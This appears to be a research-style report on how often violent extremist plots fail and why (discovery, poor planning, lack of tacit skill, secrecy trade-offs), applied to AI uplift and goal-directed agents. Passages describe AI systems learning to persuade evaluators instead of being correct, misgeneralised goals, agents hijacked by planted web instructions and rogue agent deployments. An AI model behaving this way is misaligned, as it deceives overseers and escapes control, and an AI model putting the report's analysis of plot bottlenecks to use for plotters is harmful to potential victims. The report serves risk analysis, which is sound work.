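# Why most malicious actors fail and what that implies for goal-directed AI agents

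## What counts as a malicious actor, a failed plot and a goal-directed AI agent?

Terrorism researchers study how people come to plan political violence and what happens to their plans. Most plans fail because the authorities find the plotters, the plotters bungle the attempt, or they never learn what they need to know. Now that AI systems advise people on difficult tasks and carry out long tasks on their own, this research is also useful for considering which of the obstacles that stopped human attackers would stop an AI system, or a person with its help.

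Far more people express concerning or radical views than act violently. The U.S. Capitol Police, which protects Congress, investigated 14,938 concerning statements, behaviors and communications in 2025, up from 9,474 the year before (*USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2025*, 2026). These are cases rather than people, and a concerning message need not be a threat. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) compare opinion polls with the number of known jihadists. The polls implied that about 50,000 adult Muslims in the United States, and as many in Britain, thought suicide bombing of civilians in defense of Islam was at least sometimes justified. Those who acted numbered perhaps in the hundreds. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act. Most of those who do act fail; in one large American dataset,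 about 70 percent of plots failed.

### Believing, intending and being able

Early models of radicalization tended to treat violence as the last stage of belief. In the well-known staircase model, joining a terrorist group was one step above believing that terrorism is justified. McCauley and Moskalenko instead proposed two separate pyramids. The first ranks opinions, from not caring about a cause, through sympathizing with it and justifying violence for it, to feeling a personal duty to take up violence. The second ranks actions, from doing nothing, through legal activism and illegal acts, to illegal acts that target civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and a high place in one does not imply a high place in the other.

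The general psychology of attitudes supports the split between ideas and action. In one survey that McCauley and Moskalenko cite, 91 percent of college students reported homicidal thoughts, but hardly anyone acts on such thoughts. Humam al-Balawi, who later blew himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan, spent months posting jihadist material online and did nothing more until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. Other people join in violence out of love for a friend, or for status or revenge, while holding few radical ideas. McCauley and Moskalenko suspect that means and opportunity explain better than motive why so few people act. They admit one difficult case, the rare person whose outrage at an injustice seems to lead directly from conviction to violence committed alone.

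Researchers call the move from intent to preparation "mobilization", and to count it they need a rule for when it has begun. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) provides one with its dataset, PIRUS-Plots, which covers 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2021. It defines a plot as a premeditated illegal act in which someone outside government aims to kill, injure or do substantial property damage for a political, social, economic or religious end. The plotter must also have taken at least one actionable step, such as trying to get a weapon. The definition excludes violence that flares up at a demonstration. It also excludes threats with no step behind them, which the paper calls "nebulous" and uses as a comparison group.

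A malicious actor here is a person or group that intends serious harm and has started to act on that intention. Someone who only posts threats does not qualify. PIRUS-Plots includes only people who were arrested, charged or convicted, so it misses plotters who gave up early and went unnoticed. If there are many such people, the true failure rate is higher than the recorded one.

Many of the people in this literature are lone actors. A lone actor decides on and carries out political or ideological violence alone, even if others influenced or helped. *End of the Lone Wolf* (Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues, 2017) argues against the term "lone wolf", which came from American right-wing extremists and suggests a cunning and lethality that most of these people lack. It also excludes pairs and trios, because once two people conspire, peer pressure and leadership come into play. Even so, a companion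 study of 55 cases, *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018), found that 62 percent of lone actors had contacts with radicals, extremists or terrorists, though in only two cases did anyone else push or direct the person to attack.

In the same study of 55 cases, Schuurman and colleagues separate intent from capability and hold that a person poses a real threat only with both intent and at least rudimentary capability. Capability includes equipment, the skill to use it, and the ability to overcome ordinary moral resistance to hurting people. Intent and capability also reinforce each other, because most people, they argue, cannot sustain the drive to carry out a plan without some sense that it is feasible. So help that makes a plan feel feasible might increase the number of people who try, whether or not it makes any of them more competent.

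### Four ways a plot can end

Jensen and colleagues sort plots into four outcomes, defined more narrowly than in everyday usage. A foiled plot is one that the authorities stopped before the plotters could attempt to use a weapon. A failed attack is one that the plotters attempted but that did not work because they made an error or the weapon was faulty. The third outcome is that the attackers used a weapon, whatever the result. The fourth is that they achieved their aim, which means that they killed or injured at least four people in a plot that sought mass casualties, or killed the intended victim in an assassination plot.

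The plots where attackers used a weapon include every plot that achieved its aim, so the four shares add up to more than 100 percent. A man who sets out to kill a crowd and wounds two people has succeeded by the looser standard and failed by the stricter one. The choice of standard changes the overall success rate by more than ten percentage points, so readers need to know which one a reported rate uses. Both standards measure only tactical success, not whether the violence advanced the attacker's cause.

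*The Mobilization Puzzle* is also slightly inconsistent about what counts as a failed plot. At one point it includes plotters who abandoned the attack or changed targets, but elsewhere it requires an attempt to use a weapon. The narrower definition is more useful here, because a change of heart isn't evidence of how competent a plotter is.

### Planning, skills and secrecy

A bottleneck is a step that a plot must get through and at which many plots stop. Three of them recur in the research.

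Planning means choosing an aim within one's reach and working out the steps to achieve it, in order. Skill is the ability to carry out the plan. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is hard to put into written instructions. Secrecy depends on operational security, which is what a plotter does to keep a plan from being discovered, and on avoiding leakage, which is telling or showing others, on purpose or not, that one intends or is able to do violence. A plotter who takes elaborate precautions can still leak, for instance by boasting.

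These obstacles interact. A person who lacks a skill can look for someone to teach it, but then one more person knows something about the plan. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) see the main novelty of AI-assisted planning as this: it could offer the adaptability of a human guide to someone who is still working alone. Whether it does so in practice is an empirical question, and depends partly on what AI companies notice and refuse.

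### Attempts, successes and severity

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang use a standard risk formula for catastrophic terrorism:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is the number of attacks people try in a given period, the success rate is the share that succeed, and severity is the average harm per successful attack. Multiplying the three gives expected harm. In a hypothetical country with 100 attempts a year, a 10 percent success rate and five people injured per success, expected harm is 50 injuries a year. Doubling any one factor would double that total, and reducing any one to zero would bring it to zero.

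The calculation is simple, but it requires consistent definitions. If an "attempt" is any plot with at least one actionable step behind it, the success rate must be the share of those plots that succeed. Counting only attacks in which someone tried to use a weapon gives fewer attempts and a higher success rate. Combining the number of attempts under one definition with the success rate under the other gives a meaningless result. Attackers who aim for greater severity also usually lower their odds of success, because plots aimed at mass casualties fail more often than smaller ones.

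Severity is the hardest of the three to measure because an average obscures rare disasters. In PIRUS-Plots, successful violent attacks killed 1.7 people on average and 573 in total. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing killed 168, equal to more than a quarter of that total. A small change in how often the worst attacks succeed could outweigh a large change in everything else.

Kempkey and colleagues judge that capable AI is likely to raise both the attempt rate and the success rate by lowering barriers of knowledge and execution. They call a rise in severity a "realistic possibility", though physical obstacles would limit it. They don't estimate how large any of these changes would be, and they assume that groups outside government get access to sufficiently capable systems. The formula is most useful for identifying which factor a given piece of AI help affects.

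### What an AI agent is

An AI agent receives a goal and works towards it, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, developers usually build an agent by connecting an AI model to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. The model plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and plans again. A user can ask an agent to fix a fault in a program without saying which files to open.

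There is no generally accepted definition of a goal-directed AI agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of such systems, instead uses properties that a system can have to varying degrees: it can reach a goal without precise instructions on how, it affects the world with little or no human mediation, and it acts "as if" in pursuit of an objective. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. In this report, a goal-directed AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction.

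The "as if" matters because whether such a system really wants or experiences anything is a question for the philosophy of mind. Its effects on other people don't depend on the answer, since a system can pursue a goal effectively without desiring it, as a chess program does when it wins.

### Three cases that people confuse

Warnings about AI and mass violence often run together three quite different situations.

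In the first, a person uses AI for advice. The person supplies the goal and does everything else as well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts this schematically, with the user's effective capability as a function of what the user can do unaided, what the AI can do, and what outside access the two have between them:

C(user, effective) = f(C(user), C(AI), X)

Nobody has quantified the function, and it does not necessarily increase, because poor advice can leave a user worse off. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with other available help. An AI system that repeats what the same person could have read in a library book provides no uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming.

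In the second case, an AI agent carries out a person's harmful order, such as a fraudster's instruction to steal from strangers' bank accounts. The intent is still human, but the person's own skill and patience matter much less because the agent does the work. From the fraudster's point of view, the agent is working correctly. Researchers call both this case and the first one misuse.

The third case is misalignment, in which an AI agent pursues a harmful goal of its own that neither its developer nor its user intended. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) classifies harm by the intent of the person who runs the agent, so it puts such failures under benign operators and deliberate attacks in a separate class. It also describes a hybrid, in which a hostile instruction planted on a web page redirects an agent whose owner meant no harm. The hybrid is closer to the second case, because someone other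 than the owner chose the harmful aim.

The cases call for different remedies, which can conflict. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a user who wants something terrible. They think the tradeoff is avoidable in principle and recommend measures including good governance and controls on what AI systems can do.

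The cases also enter the risk formula differently, because the number of people with violent intent limits the number of attempts in the first two but not in the third.

### Harmful goals without hatred

Every plotter in the terrorism datasets had an ideological motive, whatever their other motives. An AI agent could acquire a harmful goal in more mundane ways, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes two.

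Goal misspecification happens when the goal people give a system only approximates the one they meant. In one experiment, researchers trained AI systems on human feedback about their answers. The systems became better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers, because the feedback rewarded persuasion. An agent told to reduce the number of customers who leave a company could have the same problem, since one way to keep customers is to make it impossible to cancel.

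Goal misgeneralisation is subtler because a system can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always putting the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It was still good at getting through the level, but it was pursuing a goal the researchers hadn't intended.

A misplaced coin is far less serious than mass violence, and experts disagree about whether AI systems will ever cause harm on that scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records some who find human extinction a plausible outcome and others who think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch the problem first. The experiments do show that an AI system can competently pursue a wrong goal without malice. It could then harm people as a side effect, or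 as a means to something else.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, assessed the risk of a rogue deployment, meaning a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) organizes evidence about agents inside four AI companies under a detective's headings of means, motive and opportunity. METR judged that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not make it highly robust.

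Means and motive correspond roughly to capability and intent in terrorism research, but people and AI agents may differ greatly in how readily they act on a motive. Fear, conscience or inertia keeps nearly everyone with violent opinions from taking a first step toward violence. Developers build agents to act on their goals, so a harmful goal in an agent may meet much less of that resistance, unless training has put something in its place. The obstacles after the first step would then have to stop more of the attempts.

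## How often do violent plots fail, and at what stage?

Most violent plots in the United States fail, usually because the authorities stop them before an attack begins. The fullest evidence comes from PIRUS-Plots, a dataset of American extremist crimes from 1990 to 2021. Jensen and colleagues looked for every plot joined by each person in an older database of extremists, and recorded how it ended from court files, news reports and other public sources. Two researchers coded about 15 percent of the cases separately as a check on consistency.

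Of the 1,433 crimes, 232 were financial, such as tax fraud or sending money to a terrorist organization. The outcome figures cover only the other 1,201, which were premeditated plots against people or property. The authorities foiled about 50 percent of these plots, and a little over 8 percent were failed attacks. In 42.8 percent the attackers used a weapon, and in just over 30 percent they achieved their aim.

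These averages combine very different crimes. Some plotters wanted to wreck an empty building at night and took care that nobody would get hurt. Others wanted to kill a particular official, or as many strangers as possible. Jensen and colleagues call a violent plot low-casualty if the plotters meant to harm fewer than four people, and mass-casualty if four or more.

| Type of plot | Number | Foiled | Failed | Weapon used | Aim achieved |
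|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property crime | 243 | 14.4% | 9.1% | 76.5% | 76.1% |
| Low-casualty | 284 | 41.4% | 7.0% | 51.6% | 46.1% |
| Mass-casualty | 674 | 63.8% | 8.3% | 27.9% | 9.1% |

The cases in the last column are a subset of those under "weapon used". People who targeted property and got as far as acting nearly always did what they intended, while people who wanted to kill a crowd rarely succeeded.

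The study's headline figure, that 70 percent of plots fail, comes from the data for its statistical models, in which Jensen and colleagues counted each person in each violent plot separately. This gave 1,532 pairs of person and plot, so a conspiracy of ten people counts ten times. If each violent plot counts once, the table implies that in about 65 percent of them nobody managed to use a weapon. The difference is small, but the 70 percent figure describes outcomes for individual plotters rather than for plots.

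### Plots to kill many people

The mass-casualty row matters most for catastrophic risk. Of its 674 plots, the authorities foiled about 430, and in about 56 more the attackers tried and failed. Someone used a weapon in the remaining 188 or so, but the attackers killed or injured at least four people in only about 61 of those.

Discovery stopped 430 of these plots, nearly two thirds. About two thirds of the attacks that did take place also fell short of four casualties. Including failed attempts, 61 of the 244 attacks that plotters tried to carry out (25 percent) succeeded in causing four or more casualties. If the foiled plots had all gone ahead with the same odds, they would have produced roughly 108 more such attacks. Keeping the plot secret is the larger obstacle for these plotters, but most who manage it still fail to carry out the attack as they intended.

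This estimate assumes that the people the authorities caught were about as capable as the people they missed, which may well be false. It also depends on how the researchers sorted the cases. They put any attack that hurt four or more people in the mass-casualty group, whatever the attacker had intended, so an attacker who aimed at one person and also wounded three bystanders would raise the group's success rate. For attacks with fewer victims, and for plots that never became attacks, the researchers inferred the intention from the plotter's statements and the combination of target and weapon. Some of those inferences must be wrong. Attacks that fell short of mass casualties may still have killed people.

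### Why the success rate fell after the 1990s

The share of plots that achieved their aim fell from 48.4 percent in 1990–2000 to 25.1 percent in 2001–2010, then barely changed, at 25.4 percent in 2011–2021. The share in which attackers used a weapon fell more gradually, from 54.2 to 41.6 and then 38.5 percent. The share of failed attacks was 16.2 percent in 2001–2010, compared with 5 or 6 percent in the other two periods.

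Jensen and colleagues think part of the explanation is the expansion of counterterrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The number of FBI Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which combine federal and local investigators, grew from 35 before the attacks to more than 100 by 2005. They also point to a change in extremists' goals. Environmental and animal rights activists committed many of the property crimes of the 1990s, and as their campaigns faded, plots to cause mass casualties became the most common type.

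A rough calculation from their figures suggests that this change explains most of the fall. Leaving out financial crimes, property crimes made up about 40 percent of plots in 1990–2000, low-casualty plots 20 percent and mass-casualty plots 40 percent. By 2011–2021 the shares were about 12, 23 and 65 percent. Suppose that each type had kept the success rate in the table throughout:

1990–2000: 0.40 × 76.1 + 0.20 × 46.1 + 0.40 × 9.1 ≈ 43 percent

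2011–2021: 0.12 × 76.1 + 0.23 × 46.1 + 0.65 × 9.1 ≈ 26 percent

The change in the mix of plots alone would have lowered the success rate by about 17 percentage points, roughly three quarters of the actual 23-point drop. Better policing may explain some of the rest. In the models of violent plots, which control for the type of plot, the odds that plotters achieved their aim were 78 percent lower after 2002, but there was no statistically significant change in whether attackers got to use a weapon.

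The trend between the 1990s and the 2000s arose mostly because extremists took up a harder task, rather than because plotters became half as competent or the authorities twice as good at catching them. This matters for anyone who extrapolates from it.

### How far plots get before someone finds out

A foiled plot could be anything from a vague conversation to a van on its way to the target. To tell these apart, researchers have to record both when someone discovered a plot and how far it went afterwards. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), a brief from a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, records both for jihadist plots between 1993 and 2017.

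Of the 121 plots, 15 succeeded completely, meaning that the attackers carried out the action they had planned, however many people it killed. Another 10 succeeded in part. The authorities, relatives or members of the public foiled 82 percent of the plots at least partly, and only six failed entirely through the plotters' own doing. "Foiled" is slightly broader here than in PIRUS-Plots because it includes intervention by relatives and members of the public.

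START divides a plot into five stages: telling someone about the intention, seeking the means, training, settling on a target and method, and carrying out the attack. There was enough information to say when 114 plots were discovered. Of these, 61 were discovered at the first stage, 20 in the middle three stages, and 30 only when the plotters were already carrying out the attack. The remaining three were discovered after the plotting was over, for example through an arrest for something else.

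Plots often continued after someone discovered them. Of the 61 plots discovered at the first stage, the authorities halted 13 there and 21 more when the plotters tried to acquire the means. They let 14 run until the plotters had a plan, probably to collect enough evidence for a prosecution, and 12 run to the final stage. In most of those 12, undercover officers had supplied weapons that didn't work and waited for the suspect to try to use or collect them. In total, 42 of the 114 plots reached the final stage, but only 30 got there undetected. None of the 20 plots discovered in the middle stages got that far.

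The authorities usually have some time to act. *American jihadi terrorism* (Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that the average jihadist plot in the United States lasts about nine months before an arrest or an attack. Across all ideologies, the time may be getting shorter. In the last decade covered by PIRUS-Plots, 90 percent of plotters went from choosing a target to an attack or arrest in under a year, some in a few weeks.

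START's figures probably understate how often non-jihadist extremists succeed, because American counterterrorism concentrated on jihadists after 2001. Jensen and colleagues found that plots inspired by foreign terrorist organizations were the most likely to end in the planning stage.

### Lone actors, pairs and groups

A plotter who works alone gains secrecy but loses other people's skills. Studies of outcomes disagree about which effect is stronger.

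*An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024) used specialist risk assessments, which most researchers never see, of 143 people convicted of extremist offenses and sentenced between 1983 and 2021. The sample contained 44 lone actors, 20 people who worked in pairs and 79 who worked in groups. Jacques (2024) reported in *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study* that 30 percent of the lone actors completed their plan, compared with 40 percent of those in pairs and 41 percent of those in groups. The police and security services stopped most plots of each kind.

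START found nearly the reverse for American jihadists. Among the plotters it classed as definite or possible "lone wolves", 63.2 percent had some success, a far higher share than among those who worked in teams.

Much of this conflict may come from how START defined "lone wolf." It used the term only for people who acted without direct outside guidance and had no face-to-face contact with anyone they believed shared their views. A man who plans an attack alone but confides in an undercover agent posing as a sympathizer doesn't qualify. The definition excludes many of the solitary plotters who got caught, which makes those who remain look unusually successful. Two thirds of START's plots involved only one person, but lone wolves accounted for just 14 percent. The success figure also rests on very few cases, probably 12 out of 19.

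Kenyon and colleagues' comparison has weaknesses too. The sample includes only convicted people, so it leaves out suicide bombers who succeeded. The study also counts people rather than plots, so one completed attack by eight people would add eight completions to the total for groups. With only 44 lone actors, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 11 percentage points. In the much larger PIRUS-Plots sample, Jensen and colleagues found that acting alone had no statistically significant effect on success after they controlled for other factors.

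The evidence on whether lone actors or groups kill more people is also mixed. CNA (2025), an American research organization, scored offenders by how closely they were tied to a group. The scores formed a continuum rather than separate clusters of loners and members, and offenders with weaker ties tended to be more lethal. A separate CNA paper (2025) describes lone actors as the deadliest terrorist threat in the United States and harder to catch than people in groups. But CSIS's *Adapting to the New Terrorism Landscape 25 Years After 9/11*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, calls lone actors generally less capable and less destructive than organized groups.

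These claims can be reconciled because CSIS is comparing lone actors with al-Qaeda, which spent years preparing 19 hijackers for an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people. Few recent plotters in the United States have had comparable support. In PIRUS-Plots, people acting without direction from an extremist group were responsible for nearly 98 percent of the violent plots and attacks of 2011–2021. Lone actors can be the deadliest attackers in a country where organized groups seldom manage to attack, and still be much less dangerous than a competent organization.

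### Would the foiled plotters have attacked?

Police stings make all of these rates harder to interpret. In a sting, an informant or undercover officer befriends a suspect and may offer help with an attack. If the suspect accepts, the case ends as a foiled plot. Some of these suspects would have attacked anyway, but others might never have got beyond talk, and for them the sting adds to the number of foiled plots without preventing any violence.

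Stings are common. Among the unsuccessful jihadist plots that Gruenewald and colleagues studied, 42 percent involved undercover agents and more than 64 percent involved informants (many involved both). In one case, a 20-year-old student caught the FBI's attention with posts about joining a jihad, and an FBI informant was among the people encouraging him online. Investigators suspected him of plotting to bomb the Los Angeles subway, but he dropped the idea after hearing of another suspect's arrest. Officers later caught him trying to enter Canada on his way to Syria, and he claimed not to remember a subway plot. One could reasonably classify this as a foiled plot, an abandoned plot or barely a plot.

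Gruenewald and colleagues examined whether plotters who get caught resemble those who kill. The unsuccessful plotters were less educated and more often single, and 38 percent had been arrested before, compared with 20 percent of the killers. They also tended to choose different weapons and targets, and some had named only a general type of victim without settling on a specific target. The researchers conclude that there are reasons to doubt that the two groups are the same kind of people. However, the study included only a small number of killings, and some of the differences could reflect whom the FBI chose to investigate after 2001, when more kinds of conduct began to count as terrorism under the law.

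Nobody knows how many sting targets would have gone ahead alone, but we can calculate how much the answer could matter. Informants and undercover agents helped to foil 316 plots in PIRUS-Plots. If none of those had been real plots, the share in which attackers used a weapon would rise from 43 to about 58 percent, and most plots would no longer fail by that standard. The result for mass-casualty plots depends much less on this uncertainty. Even if none of the foiled mass-casualty plots had been real, whether or not they involved a sting, attackers would still have reached four casualties in only about 25 percent of the remaining cases.

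### Plots that nobody counts

Researchers can't measure how many plotters give up unnoticed, but recent American figures give a rough idea of how much these missing cases could change the rates.

*The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026) recorded 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots in 2025, 74 in total, up from 58 in 2024. Some of the rise may come from a better system for finding incidents. The attacks killed 50 people, 14 of them in New Orleans on New Year's Day. On these figures, 53 percent of plots ended in an attack, which seems to contradict the claim that most plots fail.

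One reason for the high share is that Zoschak and Keneally class an attack as successful if the attacker tries to use a weapon, even if the attempt fails. A larger reason could be that they excluded threats to shoot or bomb schools when they couldn't establish the motive. They estimate that between 100 and 500 of these threats might have qualified as plots. If 100 had been real plots that didn't lead to an attack, only 22 percent of all plots would have ended in one. With 500, the figure would be 7 percent. Most of the threats probably weren't serious, but the choice of which teenagers' threats to count as plots could still change the result more than any plausible change in what attackers did that year.

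The United States has no comprehensive official public database of domestic terrorism, LAist has reported, so researchers have to decide for themselves what to count, and their totals vary. Gruenewald and colleagues count 271 jihadist incidents between 1990 and 2014, more than twice the number of plots that START found over a period of the same length. CSIS's *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* draws on 750 attacks and plots of all ideologies since 1994, counting only those intended to have a broad psychological impact. *What Went Wrong* (2025), which compares unsuccessful and completed far-right plots, starts from the observation that terrorist plots fail more often than they succeed. Much of this research supports that general finding, but precise success rates from different datasets aren't directly comparable because they don't measure the same thing.

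Most of these datasets also depend on what journalists and courts happened to record. The 55-case study of lone actors by Schuurman and colleagues used a codebook with 198 variables, and researchers can fill in that many details only for people with a long public record, such as notorious killers. A man whom the police quietly talked out of an attack may leave no public record. START's *Comparing Failed, Foiled, Completed and Successful Terrorist Attacks* warns that public sources may omit information known only to intelligence agencies, which could include plots they disrupted in secret.

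## Why do plotters plan badly and struggle to learn the skills they need?

Discovery stops most mass-casualty plots, but even among the mass-casualty attacks that plotters attempted in PIRUS-Plots, three quarters caused fewer than four casualties. This is partly because attackers often have little relevant training. Practice could make up for this but is hard to do in secret, and the plans that would do the most damage also demand the most skill.

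### How lone actors prepare

The most detailed evidence on preparation comes from a study by Schuurman and colleagues of 55 lone actors in Europe and North America. From an existing dataset of 119 lone actors, they selected the 43 whose preparations they could find the most information about. They then added 12 other well-documented cases, eight of them Dutch. They recorded what each person did to build up motivation or capability and, where possible, when.

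At least 71 percent of these lone actors did some planning, even if only rudimentary, and 11 percent acted spontaneously, for instance when they came across a suitable target. On average they chose a target late, often after they had begun to gather the means for an attack. Schuurman and colleagues suggest that many lone actors want to do "something" before they think much about what it will be. Some may fit their intentions to the means they already have, rather than look for the means to carry out a plan.

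Few plotters had much training. Firearms were the most common weapon, chosen by 62 percent, but only 15 percent of the sample had a military or paramilitary background. About 35 percent took firearms training, and 33 percent practiced shooting by themselves. Information on training was missing in another 29 percent of cases, so the true share who trained could be from 35 to 64 percent. Only 13 percent are known to have looked for money beyond their existing income, which fits the cheap and simple attacks most of them planned.

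Limited skill may help explain why lone actors kill fewer people per attack than groups. Schuurman and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 0.62 deaths per lone-actor attack, compared with about 1.6 for groups. They also cite research that found the opposite in the United States, possibly because guns are easier to get there.

These 55 people were probably more capable than most plotters. About 74 percent of them carried out an attack, though some of the attacks failed, and the authorities arrested the rest at an advanced stage. Only about 35 percent of the violent plots in PIRUS-Plots got as far as using a weapon. If plotters who gave up or were stopped by police early on had less training than those who got further, the figures for this group overstate how well prepared the typical plotter is.

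The data have other weaknesses. One researcher coded every case, and no one formally tested whether a second person would have made the same judgments. The team had police files for only five cases and relied on court documents, biographies and news reports for the others. Most cases date from before 2011, so they provide little evidence about people who learned mainly online.

### How a setback can end a plot

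Schuurman and colleagues hold that motivation depends on believing the plan is feasible. If so, lack of skill can also make a plotter less motivated to continue. Someone who can't find a teacher, or whose first attempt at a difficult step fails, loses time and has less reason to think the plan can work. They may quit, delay or settle for something smaller.

If this is right, a setback does more damage than its practical consequences suggest. A two-week delay would hardly matter to a company with a fixed goal and a budget, but it could end a plot that depends on one person's confidence.

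Schuurman and colleagues assumed this rather than showing it. They studied people who had attacked or come close, so their sample can't show how often discouragement stops everyone else. The late choice of targets offers some indirect support, because it suggests that people's sense of what is feasible shapes what they decide to do. But some plotters carry on after repeated failures. The best-known example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, discussed below.

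### Complicated plots fail more often

START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016) examines 504 plots in the United States between 1980 and 2015, drawn from the American Terrorism Study, a database built mainly from federal court records. The paper's success rates are higher than those in PIRUS-Plots, partly because it counts partial successes and includes many attacks by environmental extremists, who usually succeeded. For 342 of the plots, the researchers could count the known preparatory acts, such as meeting about the plot or buying a weapon.

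| Known preparatory acts | Plots | Full or partial success |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 147 | 68.0% |
| 3–5 | 64 | 60.9% |
| 6–10 | 50 | 54.0% |
| More than 10 | 81 | 23.5% |

Plots that took longer also failed more often, though the pattern is less regular. Plotters succeeded at least partly in 83 percent of plots that took three weeks or less and in 66 percent of those that took between three weeks and three months. The rate was 37.5 percent for plots of three to four months and about 60 percent for longer ones. Only 16 plots took three to four months, so their low rate may be due to chance. If all plots of more than three months are combined, the rate is 57 percent, which makes the decline look steadier.

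Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues (2021), in *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors*, used a later version of the same database and rated each plot's sophistication by its type of weapon. Of the most sophisticated plots, 56 percent involved six or more preparatory acts, compared with 15 percent of the least sophisticated. More sophisticated plots were more likely to fail, according to a summary by IUPUI, the university where one of the researchers taught.

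There are at least two reasons to expect this. One is arithmetic. If a plan has *n* necessary steps and each has an independent probability *p* of going well, the whole plan works with probability

P(success) = pⁿ

If a plotter has a 95 percent chance of success at each step, a three-step plan works 86 percent of the time and a twelve-step plan works 54 percent of the time. The difference is probably larger in practice, because complicated plans tend to include harder steps. Each step also gives someone a chance to notice the plot. Smith and colleagues reason that the more often a person repeats a behavior, the more likely a third party is to see it and tell the police.

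The pattern may also come partly from how the researchers counted preparatory acts. Most of the known acts appear in indictments, where prosecutors list what the defendants did to further a conspiracy. A plot that the FBI watched for months before making arrests will have a long list. If an attacker succeeded and died, much of the preparation may never have come to light. So the failed plots might look more complicated than the successful ones even if they weren't.

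Differences between ideologies are a stronger reason to doubt that complexity alone causes plots to fail. In Smith and colleagues' data, 67 percent of far-left plots involved six or more preparatory acts, 92 percent were in the most sophisticated category, and more than half took over nine months, yet 76 percent of them succeeded at least partly. Plots inspired by al-Qaeda were also elaborate, with 56 percent involving six or more acts and 71 percent in the top category, but 75 percent of them failed.

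One difference is that people acting alone were behind fewer than one in ten far-left plots but more than six in ten al-Qaeda-inspired plots. Another is timing. Smith and colleagues describe left-wing terrorism as a historic threat that other movements had since overtaken, while the al-Qaeda-inspired plotters faced the much larger counterterrorism effort after the September 11 attacks. The data can't separate these explanations, but they show that organized groups have carried out complicated plots fairly reliably in some circumstances.

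In START's data, people who worked alone succeeded at least partly in 50 percent of plots, groups of two or three in 61 percent, and groups of four or more in 73 percent. Smith and colleagues had expected larger groups to fail more often because more people would know about the plan. START suggests that groups do better because their members can divide the preparations, while a lone actor has to do everything, but it calls this largely conjecture. Groups may also be more likely to include someone with the skills the plan requires.

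### Practical skill

*Beyond the Internet*, by the political scientist Michael Kenney (2010), gives the fullest account of why such knowledge is hard to get. It distinguishes *techne*, abstract technical knowledge that can be written down as explicit steps and is the same everywhere, from *mētis*, practical skill that is tacit and varies with local conditions. A medical student can learn anatomy from a textbook but learns to examine a frightened patient by examining patients. Kenney argues that militants can get plenty of techne but little mētis online, and that this is one likely reason why al-Qaeda used the internet so little for training.

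In the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), Kenney concludes that well-educated people don't necessarily make good terrorists. For example, medical doctors were behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007. Two years earlier, men whom Kenney describes as petty criminals had bombed London's transport system, killing 56 people, including themselves. Kenney spent five months doing fieldwork in Britain and Spain, interviewing militants, including former Guantánamo detainees, and dozens of police and intelligence officials, and compared their accounts with court documents and news reports.

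Experience of violence doesn't necessarily transfer to a new setting either. Two of the men al-Qaeda first chose as pilots for the September 11 attacks had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia. In California they struggled to rent an apartment and learn English, let alone fly. The men who replaced them had lived in Germany for years and already knew how to get by in a Western country. Kenney makes a similar point about the 2004 Madrid train bombers, several of whom had lived in Spain for years and worked in the drug trade.

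The petty criminals may have done better than the doctors because of instruction rather than street experience, since two of the London bombers had trained in Pakistan. Kenney treats that training as secondary to what they knew from growing up in Britain. But knowing a country is a different skill from using a weapon, and two attacks aren't enough to show which mattered more. The comparison does support the narrower claim that a demanding education is no substitute for relevant practice.

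### The conflict between practice and secrecy

Trainee surgeons practice under supervisors who point out their mistakes, but plotters who practice risk being noticed by neighbors or the police. Plotters who avoid practice for that reason stay unskilled and make mistakes that the police can also notice. Kenney thinks this dilemma became worse after the attacks in Madrid and London, as the Spanish and British governments watched militants more closely.

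*Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008), which also came from Kenney's fieldwork, found that militants learn to carry out attacks mostly through hands-on training from other militants. Both common ways of organizing a plot hinder this learning. Some conspirators keep each part of the plot separate so that one arrest won't expose everyone, but then novices have little contact with more experienced members. In other plots, the same few people do everything, so nobody specializes or becomes very good at one task. Even a group that succeeds may have little chance to apply what it learned or teach it to others. The Madrid bombers, for example, were careless enough that investigators soon identified them.

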